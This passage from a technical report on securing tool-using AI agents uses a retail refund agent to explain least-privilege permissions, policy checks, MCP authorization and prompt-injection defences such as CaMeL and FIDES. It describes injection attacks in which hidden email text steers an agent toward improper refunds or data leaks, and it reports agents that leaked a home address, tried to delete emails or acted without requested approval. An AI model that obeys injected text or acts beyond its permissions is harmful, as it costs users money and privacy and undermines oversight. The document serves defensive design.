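Sandboxes and standing rules don't rely on the agent's judgment, but someone still has to decide what they allow. That decision is usually based on the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites the paper usually credited with it, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

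Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does the same job every day, but an agent's needs can change while it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" says. At first the agent only needs to find that email. Once it has read the list, it also needs to read recent messages and post a summary of them on Slack. Nobody could have set the right permissions beforehand without knowing what was in the email. An attacker can exploit this by hiding text in one of those messages to make the agent ask for more access.

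Business agents typically receive a fixed set of credentials at set-up, covering every tool their role might require, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the agents' main selling point, their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools at the start.

### Five layers of limits

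A company can limit an agent at several points, and each limit leaves gaps that another can cover.

| Layer | Limit for the refund agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tools offered | Four tools, with no browser or database access | Misuse of those four |
| Read or write | `read_mail` and `get_order` cannot change anything | Reading more records than the case needs |
| Arguments | `issue_refund` pays no more than the order cost, to the original card | A refund for a kettle that was never cracked |
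| Rates and spending | $2,000 of refunds a day | Losses below the cap |
| Destinations | Replies go only to the address on the order | Wrong or private information in the reply |

Removing a tool is the simplest of these limits, but also the crudest. Shi and colleagues tested a defence in which a model picked the tools for each task beforehand and the harness removed the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than their own system and caused the agent to fail more ordinary tasks, because it could only allow or block a whole tool, whatever its arguments.

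Argument checks are more precise, but developers often have to add them themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited commonly control which tools an agent has but don't check by default whether it may make a particular call. Without that check, an agent with a refund tool could refund any order to any card.

A spending cap limits the damage when the other rules have a loophole. Suppose attackers find a way to get $40 refunds they aren't owed, and the agent pays one every ten seconds. A daily cap of $2,000 reduces the retailer's loss in the first hour from $14,400 to $2,000. But an attacker who uses up the daily budget also stops honest customers from getting their money, so the retailer also needs a limit for each customer and a person to handle refunds once the budget runs out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner,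 2026) lists attacks that block a service or waste a user's money among the threats that designers of permission systems have mostly ignored.

Agents that run code also need a sandbox to limit their network access. In 2026, test agents at some AI laboratories reached the systems of other organisations because the laboratories had misconfigured the agents' isolation. The refund agent can send data out only through `send_reply`, so the harness should fill in the recipient from the order rather than let the model choose it.

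### A policy for refunds

A default-deny policy refuses every call that no rule allows. For `issue_refund`, it could look like this:

```
ALLOW issue_refund(order, amount, card) IF
    the order belongs to the customer who sent the message
    AND the amount is above $0 and no more than the price paid
    AND the card is the one that paid for the order
    AND the order has had no earlier refund
DENY every other call to issue_refund
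```

The model supplies only the order number, the amount and the card. The harness gets the other facts from the retailer's records, so the model can't make a $400 refund valid by claiming the kettle cost $400.

For the cracked kettle, the check goes like this:

1. The model requests a $40 refund on order 1042, to the card ending 7719.
2. The harness looks up the order. It belongs to the sender, cost $40, was a purchase on that card and has had no refund.
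3. All the conditions hold, so the harness marks the order as refunded and sends the payment.

Suppose hidden text in the email leads the model to request a $400 refund on the same order to a card ending 0358. The order still belongs to the sender and has had no refund, but the amount is too high and the card is wrong. The harness sends no payment and returns the reason to the model. If the model tries again with $40 and the attacker's card, the card condition still fails. The model can obtain only the refund the customer was entitled to request.

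Some details of this policy are easy to get wrong. Anyone can put another person's address in the "from" line of an email, so the retailer should have customers log in or otherwise verify who sent the message. The harness also has to mark the order before it pays the refund. Otherwise, two copies of the agent handling two emails about the kettle at the same moment could both find no earlier refund and both pay.

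The policy will also refuse some legitimate refunds. A customer who bought a kettle and a toaster in one order can get only one refund, even if both arrive broken. The retailer could fix this by replacing the last condition with a limit on the total:

new refund + earlier refunds on the order ≤ price paid

If the customer has since cancelled her card, the case is harder, and the harness should probably pass it to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a permission system by the attacks it stops, the legitimate requests it refuses, the effort it requires from users and the delay it adds.

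### Where the check should run

Text that misleads the model about a refund can also mislead it about a rule in its prompt, so software should enforce the refund conditions. The check also has to cover every route to the payment system. Shi and colleagues offer a version of Progent that sits between an existing agent and its outside tools, so the user doesn't have to change the agent's code. However, this version can't check tools built into the agent. The retailer should therefore enforce the refund conditions in the payment service, where they also apply to any other agent or program that tries to issue a refund.

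### When a model writes the policy

The refund policy is short because the agent does one job. A general assistant would need a new policy for each request, and few users could write one. Progent has a language model do it:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy. It hasn't yet seen any outside data that could mislead it.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy and refuses any call that the policy doesn't allow.
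3. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. If the new one allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the automatic route is open only when:

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

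In the to-do example, limiting Slack messages to the user's own account narrows the agent's permissions, so it needs no approval. Adding permission to send email would expand them. If hidden text leads the model to propose this expansion, the solver still detects it and triggers a request for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data.

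| How the policy was made | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| A model wrote it once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| The model also updated it, and software approved every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, another set of attacks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks.

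The 1.0% figure is impressive, but it doesn't test the solver's guarantee. The researchers had the software approve every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the figure mostly measures how well the model wrote policies. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who caught every inappropriate rule, which people in most approval experiments could not do. But only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would at least see few requests.

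Both the agent and the policy writer ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models resist these attacks better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool result could cause an update to loosen them. The solver partly addresses this objection by preventing the policy from loosening without approval, but it can't determine whether loosening it would be harmful. Most of the successful attacks in ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and the researchers doubt that a person could have told the two kinds apart without knowing which tools to trust.

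Progent also doesn't control what an agent writes in its replies, and these can be dangerous too. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and that a buyer went to his house.

### Calculating the smallest permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions instead of asking a model to choose them. It uses OAuth, a standard that lets software use someone's account without knowing their password. For example, the user logs in with Google and agrees to a list of scopes, each permitting a set of operations such as reading calendar events. Google then gives the software a temporary credential limited to those scopes.

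Finding the smallest set of scopes is harder than it sounds, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route. MiniScope takes the list of operations the agent plans to use and solves this problem:

minimise cost₁x₁ + cost₂x₂ + …, so that at least one chosen scope permits each planned operation

Here x is 1 if MiniScope chooses a scope and 0 if it doesn't, and a scope's weight is the number of operations it permits. Suppose one scope permits five operations, including reading events, and another permits twelve, including reading and deleting events. For a plan that only reads events, MiniScope chooses the first scope, for a total weight of 5. If the plan also deletes an event, MiniScope chooses only the second scope, for a total of 12, because that scope already permits reading and adding the first would raise the total to 17.

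MiniScope then asks the user to allow the scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse them. It keeps the user's real credential from the agent and provides a temporary one that works only with MiniScope. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it and attaches the real credential if the call is within the permissions the user granted.

The researchers compared MiniScope with language models on computer-generated requests for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Three leading commercial models of 2025 chose the smallest sufficient permissions 70–83% of the time, and two open models 20–34% of the time. The commercial models often asked for too much access and rarely for too little. They made more mistakes when a task involved several applications, and each of these complex requests cost about six cents to process with a model. MiniScope's calculation added 1–6%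 to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues also checked how ChatGPT and Claude connect to outside services and found six connections with more access than their listed features needed.

| Connection | Operations permitted | Operations permitted by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
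| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as read-only, but the permissions it requested would also have let ChatGPT change and delete emails. The companies may have fixed these connections since the study appeared in December 2025. Some ordinary software also requests unnecessary permissions. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research in which 18.5% of OAuth set-ups on the web did so.

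An agent that goes wrong can do damage with permissions it doesn't need for its task. Summer Yue's agent needed only read access to suggest which emails to delete. If she had granted only read access through a system like MiniScope, the agent's attempt to delete emails would have triggered a new permission request, which she could have refused.

MiniScope doesn't check the arguments in a tool call, so an agent with permission to send email can email anyone. Users could also get too many permission requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, they had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautiously they granted access.

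A task may not have a single smallest sufficient permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Suppose the retailer's agent has to tell a customer when her parcel will arrive. It could use a permission to read everything about her, or one to read the delivery date of every customer's order. Either is enough, and neither includes the other. Counting the operations each permission allows can't determine which is better, because that depends on which leak the retailer fears more.

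### Who controls the policy in practice

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. More than half of the systems required little effort, but none had all three qualities. Six have users write their rules in ordinary language, and another five predict the policy from the user's request or other context without asking for rules. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

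The commercial products they tried in May and June 2026 had different problems:

- Claude's chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval", but with that setting on, it created an email draft without asking. The researchers found no way to turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool.
- Claude Cowork users couldn't withdraw an agent's access to a folder from inside the app. New sessions started without it, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them.
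- ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered. But in agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers found no permission settings, and the agent could open Gmail freely.

These products change quickly, so some of this may already be out of date. The researchers also had to infer from the outside how the products work.

A retailer can pay a developer to write exact rules, but someone using an assistant at home probably won't write any. A sensible compromise is for an organisation to set the outer limits and let a model set tighter ones for each task. Progent supports this, because a policy its model writes can't permit anything the organisation's rules forbid.

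### When software ignores the decision

Software outside the model can have bugs too. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave refused actions undone and whether they finish approved ones. Both matter because an agent that did nothing would pass the first test.

Three recent models each handled 100 retail cases twice, once with the action approved and once with it refused. They carried out none of the 300 refused actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In five of the seven failures, the model asked for confirmation again instead of acting, in one case because of a price difference.

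The frameworks around the models did much worse in some tests. CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after resuming a paused run. It had saved the approvals but never put the actions back in its queue. After the code was repaired, it carried out all 672. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a single reply.

The framework Agno could act on an approval that no longer applied. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno still made the transfer in all four approved runs with each model. Checking the reserve again just before the transfer would have prevented this.

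Deng and colleagues also replayed public workflows from n8n, a platform for automating tasks. Four of the 59 workflows they could compare carried out the action after a person clicked "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer, including one that published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path set the status to "Approved".

Many of the cases were selected to expose problems, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are. But any company can run the basic test by rejecting a fake refund and then checking in the payment system that no money moved.

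### Whose account does the agent use?

An agent that logs in with a retail employee's account can do everything the employee can, and the records attribute its actions to the employee. If the agent has its own identity, the retailer can see what it did and shut it off without locking anyone out. The retailer's order system must also identify whom the agent is working for. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* describes a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth with credentials made for agents, so that a user can delegate limited access that auditors can trace.

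IMDA's framework sets a useful ceiling: the rights that a user delegates to an agent should not exceed her own. Together with least privilege, this gives:

agent's rights ⊆ user's rights ∩ agent's maximum rights ∩ rights the task needs

Suppose an employee may approve refunds of up to $100, and the agent's account allows up to $500. When the agent works for her, its limit should be $100. Otherwise, she could get around her own limit by asking the agent to make a $300 refund. For the kettle, the agent's limit should be $40.

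Credentials should also expire soon after the task ends, so that a thief has little time to use a stolen one. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, whatever its reasoning. He proposes working out access afresh from the maximum allowed for the agent's role, a classifier's estimate of what the task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. The list could stop an agent from having permission to read customer files and email outsiders at the same time.

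If the harness keeps the credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, as MiniScope does, the agent can't copy the credential into an email. But the agent can still misuse the account through any call the harness permits.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client in the harness calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July, sets out how a client gets access to a protected server:

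1. The client sends a request without a credential. The server refuses it and should name the scope required, such as `files:read`.
2. The client sends the user to a login page, where she authorises the access.
3. The client receives a credential that works only for that server, and sends it with every request.
4. If a later request needs more access, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the user for it, which the specification calls step-up authorisation.

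Step-up authorization suits agents well because they can start with little access and ask for more when the task requires it. But the client should request the old scopes along with the new one so that earlier work doesn't break. An agent's access therefore tends to grow during a long job, unless the client drops scopes it no longer needs.

The specification also leaves a lot to the developers of the client and server. Authorisation is optional, so a company can't assume that a tool checks credentials just because it uses MCP. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client take their credentials from the local environment rather than through MCP's authorisation process. If a server doesn't name the scope it needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. The specification intends that list to cover only basic functions, but a careless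 developer could list every scope.

The user's consent at the login page covers scopes, not individual tool calls. A scope for refunds would permit a $400 refund as well as a $40 one. The specification allows a server to require different scopes depending on a request's arguments, so the retailer could require an extra scope for refunds above $100. The retailer would still need its own policy to check the order and the card.

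None of these methods is specific to agents. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the July revision introduced no fundamentally new ideas about authorisation, and that ordinary login systems have for years used step-up and the other methods the revision refined.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent may hand part of its job to another agent, which rarely needs the same access. If the refund agent starts another agent to summarise the day's complaints, the new agent needs `read_mail` but not `issue_refund`.

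*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to enforce access limits for coding agents. Before reading the project's files or any tool output, the system predicts what access the whole task will need. The harness checks this prediction and uses it to set an upper limit on access. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, it proposes how much access the sub-agent should get, and the harness derives the sub-agent's permissions from the upper limit. Hidden text in a file might lead the main agent to request more access, but it can't raise the upper limit. If the prediction is wrong, the limit will block necessary work or allow too much access.

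Shi and colleagues instead applied a single Progent policy to a coordinator and six specialised agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They chose one policy because all the agents worked for the same user. However, a shared policy lets each agent do anything that any of the others is allowed to do, so the agent that summarises complaints could also issue refunds.

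### The confused deputy

The refund agent serves thousands of customers through one account, which can refund any order. Suppose a man asks for a refund on a stranger's order. If the payment system checks only the agent's account, it will issue the refund even though he has no right to the money.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for him. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* traces the problem to systems that confuse authority, the right to act, with designation, the choice of what to act on. Here the agent uses its own right to issue refunds on an order number the man supplies. A polite request with someone else's order number is enough, without any hidden text. The condition that the order must belong to the sender prevents this because it tests the customer's rights instead of the agent's.

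Servers can be confused deputies too. If the order server passed the agent's credential on to the payment server, the payment server might accept a request that nobody had authorised. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to accept only credentials issued for them and forbids them to pass on any others.

In 2026, attackers appear to have exploited an agent of this kind at Meta. Michael and Roesner cite a June report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. They use the case to argue that a customer-service agent's permissions must not depend on any one user's wishes. The hackers could only have succeeded if the bot had power over accounts that didn't belong to them and nothing outside the bot reliably checked who owned those accounts.

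A narrower set of tools might not have solved this, because a support agent must be able to help any customer with her own account. So its access has to change with each conversation. The retailer could have the customer log in first, then give the agent a short-lived credential that works only for her orders.

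## What if the agent reads text written by an attacker?

Limits on tools give less protection when the agent reads text written by an attacker. Suppose the refund agent's permitted tools let it look up any customer's order. Hidden text in an email leads the model to find another customer's order and put her home address in the reply. As in the earlier invoice example, every call is permitted and only the combination does harm.

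The retailer can block this route by making `get_order` return only the sender's own orders. But somebody has to think of each route in advance, which gets harder as the agent gets more tools. Security researchers have therefore proposed rules about which kinds of access an agent shouldn't combine, and designs that stop outside text from determining the agent's actions.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once:

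- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

An attacker can trick an agent into sending him private data if the agent has access to that data, reads text the attacker wrote, and can send data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. The third is easy to overlook, because almost any tool that contacts the internet can send data out.

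Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that filters that only detect suspicious text became weaker when attacks adapted to them.

The refund agent has the whole trifecta, because it reads order records, reads strangers' emails and sends replies. If `get_order` returns only the sender's orders, most of the danger disappears, since an attacker who emails the agent can get only his own data. Some danger remains because an honest customer may forward a message that someone else wrote, which is another reason to send replies only to the address on the order.

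Willison's rule covers only data theft. Without `send_reply`, the refund agent would probably satisfy the rule, but it could still pay $400 to the wrong card.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and also covers harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
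- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation". The refund agent has all three. It would still have them without `send_reply`, because issuing a refund changes something.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. It could remove A by reading only messages from trusted senders, remove B by working in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. The first two options wouldn't work for the retailer, whose customers are strangers and whose agent has to look up their orders. The retailer would have to restrict C by having an employee approve every refund and reply, but in the earlier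 example, reviewing a $40 refund cost slightly more than it saved.

The retailer could try other validation instead. Its software checks on refunds probably count, but the wording of a reply is much harder to validate.

The rule applies to each session separately, so the retailer could also have one session read the email and a new one handle the order. This works only if the first session passes on something too limited to contain instructions, such as an order number. A summary may include the attacker's instructions.

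Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that a person may approve a harmful action without reviewing it. The rule also doesn't cover how to build an agent that needs all three properties but acts too often for a person to supervise.

### Six designs that separate instructions from data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current kinds of model, so each design gives up some flexibility.

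| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | False data inside a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer, such as yes or no, and another step combines the answers | A wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
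| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without reading outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Misleading text from the second model |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the outside data | False data inside a planned call |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's message once the model has chosen an action | The wrong action at the start |

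Context minimisation is the only one of these defences that works by deleting text. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the harness deletes the customer's message. The model then writes the quote from the search results alone, so the plea for a discount can't affect the quote.

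Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the action-selector and context minimisation for a furniture shop's chatbot, which does much the same job as the refund agent. The action-selector is very safe if every action on its list is harmless, but it refuses reasonable requests that nobody anticipated.

### Planning before reading

An assistant that uses plan-then-execute must decide what to do before it sees any outside data. In the researchers' example, a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, and leaves the body of the email blank. The harness then makes the calls and fills in the body.

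Anyone can send the user a calendar invitation, so the calendar may contain an attacker's text. The model chose the two calls and the recipient before the agent read the calendar, so that text can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the email to John Doe.

This design would suit the retailer's delivery questions. The plan would be to read the message, look up the order and reply. Since `issue_refund` isn't in the plan, no email could cause a payment.

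Refunds are harder because the agent can't know whether to pay until it has read the complaint. A plan that always included `issue_refund` would refund everyone who wrote in. The plan also leaves the order number to be filled in later. If it left the amount and card blank as well, hidden text could supply $400 and a stranger's card, so the retailer would still need the argument checks described earlier.

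### One model reads and another acts

The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, handles refunds better. A privileged model can request tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. For the cracked kettle, it could work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the retailer's instructions and the tool descriptions, but not the email.
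2. It requests `read_mail`. The harness stores the email as `$MESSAGE` and tells the model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the order number and the type of complaint in `$MESSAGE`.
4. The harness checks that the order number contains only digits and that the complaint is on a fixed list: "damaged", "late" or "other". It rejects anything else.
5. The privileged model looks up the order and requests a refund of the recorded price to the original card.
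6. The quarantined model drafts a reply. The harness sends it to the address on the order without showing it to the privileged model.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to pay $400 to another card, only the quarantined model reads it. That model might give the wrong order number or report a late kettle as damaged, but its answer cannot include an amount or a card. The attacker can therefore gain no more than a customer could by lying about a broken kettle.

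The reply is still a weak point. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the quarantined model can write whatever the attacker wants, including any private data it has been given. The retailer could give the model only the item's name and the refund amount to draft the reply, and withhold the email. That would keep the attacker's text out, but the reply couldn't answer anything else the customer had asked.

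### CaMeL turns the request into a program

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the dual-model design with a program and a label on every value. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a program that sets out the tool calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) specifies that the program uses a restricted form of Python.
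2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, executes it line by line. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
3. When the program needs to understand untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. The interpreter links the answer to the text behind it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against the company's policies. If a policy forbids the call, the interpreter refuses it.

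A simplified program for the refund agent might look like this:

```
message = read_mail(new_message)
claim = quarantined_model("Which order? Is the item damaged?", message)
order = get_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.damaged:
    issue_refund(order.number, order.price_paid, order.card)
    send_reply(order.email, "We have refunded your " + order.item)
```

The model writes all six lines before anyone opens the email. Text hidden in the email can influence whether `claim.damaged` is true, and so whether the agent pays. But it can't add a line, and no line takes an amount or a card from the email.

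When the program combines two values, the software has to combine their labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for this. A combination keeps the sources of all its parts, like the file lineage in Hossain and colleagues' monitor. But only people who may read every part may read the whole. If x and y are two pieces of data:

permitted readers of the combination = readers of x ∩ readers of y

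Suppose a reply includes Ana's order and, by mistake, Ben's address. The shop's staff may read both, but Ana may read only her order and Ben only his address, so only the staff may read the whole reply. A policy that allows data to go only to its permitted readers would stop the agent from sending the reply to Ana.

Source labels need more careful policies. The card number comes from the shop's records, but the customer's email determined which record the agent opened, so a strict system lists both the records and the email as sources. A policy that refused every payment influenced by outside text would therefore block every refund, and the retailer would have to make an exception for orders that belong to the logged-in customer.

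### Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also uses labels. The model chooses each step as it goes, so FIDES doesn't need a complete program in advance. When a tool returns data, FIDES shows the model the trusted fields and replaces the untrusted ones with variable names. In an order record, for example, the model might see the price but not a delivery note that the customer typed.

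The model can pass a hidden value to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and a policy can let the agent act on that answer because a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction. In answer to a second question, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, which the first model passes to the calendar tool without reading them.

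The model may also read a hidden value in full. The software then treats everything the model does next as untrusted and refuses any consequential call, such as a payment.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals, divided among four settings. Pairing each task with every goal from the same setting gives 949 attack cases. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Researchers also run the ordinary tasks without attacks to see how much useful work a defence prevents.

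Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in 2025. The percentages here are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
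| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with label checks. That comparison is useful to a company that has already decided to use such checks. For a company that is still deciding, the more relevant comparison is with the undefended agent, which completed 84% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 50% for FIDES.

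Stopping every attack is also easier in a benchmark than in a business. Costa and colleagues knew which fields the AgentDojo attacks target and marked them all as untrusted. The retailer would have to work out for itself which fields attacks could come from, and the labels would not protect it from attacks in any field it wrongly trusted.

Better models lose less useful work. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

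Peters-Gill and colleagues published a newer test of CaMeL in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo so that a main agent delegates work to specialised agents, and gave each agent its own CaMeL. They set no label policies, so the only protection came from separating the plan from the data.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
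| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent included outside text in the instructions it passed to another. The researchers then built a version that sends instructions and data separately, and it stopped every attack.

CaMeL made the agents less useful, though. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, it reduced the share they completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences, but on four of five models it also prevented more ordinary work than any other defence.

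GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Judging by this test alone, a company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would lose useful work and gain no security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to fool the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that all the models tested in a public competition were susceptible to hidden instructions.

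The argument for separation therefore depends on attacks the benchmark doesn't contain, and on how much damage one could do. A retailer has fairly little to lose if its software already caps each refund at the order's price and sends it only to the original card. If its agent could also read every customer's records, one successful attack could expose them all, and the work lost to separation would be easier to justify.

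A company also can't assume that a simpler version of CaMeL will protect it as well. *INFUSE* (2026) tested one that kept the idea of a policy based only on the trusted request, but left out the interpreter and quarantined model. Attacks succeeded about as often as before, while GPT-4o-mini's task completion fell from 54.0% to 31.5%. The result applies only to that adaptation, which checked commands on a computer, but it suggests that much of CaMeL's protection comes from the missing parts.

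### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

All these designs struggle when a user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the user says "Pay the bill in this file", the amount and recipient come from the file, and if the user says "Do everything on my to-do list", even the actions come from the list. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as ones where the agent must see the data to know what to do next, compared with 10% for travel and 5% for office work. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were of this kind, and it blocked them by design.

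These are also the tasks on which agents most need protection. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, 87.5% of attacks succeeded if the user had left the choice of action to outside text, compared with at most 64% if the user had named the action.

A company can make such tasks safer by limiting the quarantined model to a few fixed choices. The retailer's model could choose between "refund", "delivery question" and "pass to an employee", with a separate fixed plan for each. A to-do list that could contain anything can't be reduced to a few choices, so a person would have to approve the actions it leads to.

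### Wrong data in a permitted action

Separation protects the choice of actions better than their content. An email can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, which the agent will send to the right person. If a customer lies about a cracked kettle, the refund will be wrong even though every label is accurate.

Labels also follow data only when the agent copies or processes it. They don't cover what someone can infer from the agent's behaviour, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. If the refund agent always refers customers who have a fraud warning to an employee, a customer who is referred could guess that she has one, even though the agent never copied the warning into a reply.

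### The work of running these systems

Someone has to label the data and write the policies. Some labels are easy to infer. For example, the people allowed to read an email are usually its sender and recipients. Other labels take judgment, and business records often mix the company's own data with text from outsiders. Ma and colleagues note that tracking where information comes from protects an agent only if the policies are correct.

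CaMeL also needs precise descriptions of what each tool returns, because the model writes its program before it sees any results. To use the price in an order record, for example, the model must already know what the price field is called, whereas an ordinary agent can read the record and find it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both of their benchmarks, though they consider this a modest task that a company does only once for each set of tools.

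The extra model calls take time and money. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text, and noted that CaMeL's programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool call. FIDES needs extra turns whenever it asks the quarantined model a question, and its designers hadn't yet tried to make it efficient. A customer waiting in a live chat might notice a few more seconds, though one who emails about a kettle won't.

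## What is gained and lost by giving the model fewer tokens?

CaMeL and FIDES make an agent more expensive to run, but an organisation can make any agent cheaper by giving the model less text in each call. A shorter context sometimes makes the agent more accurate too, but the harness may cut a fact or instruction that the agent needed.

### Why agents use so many tokens

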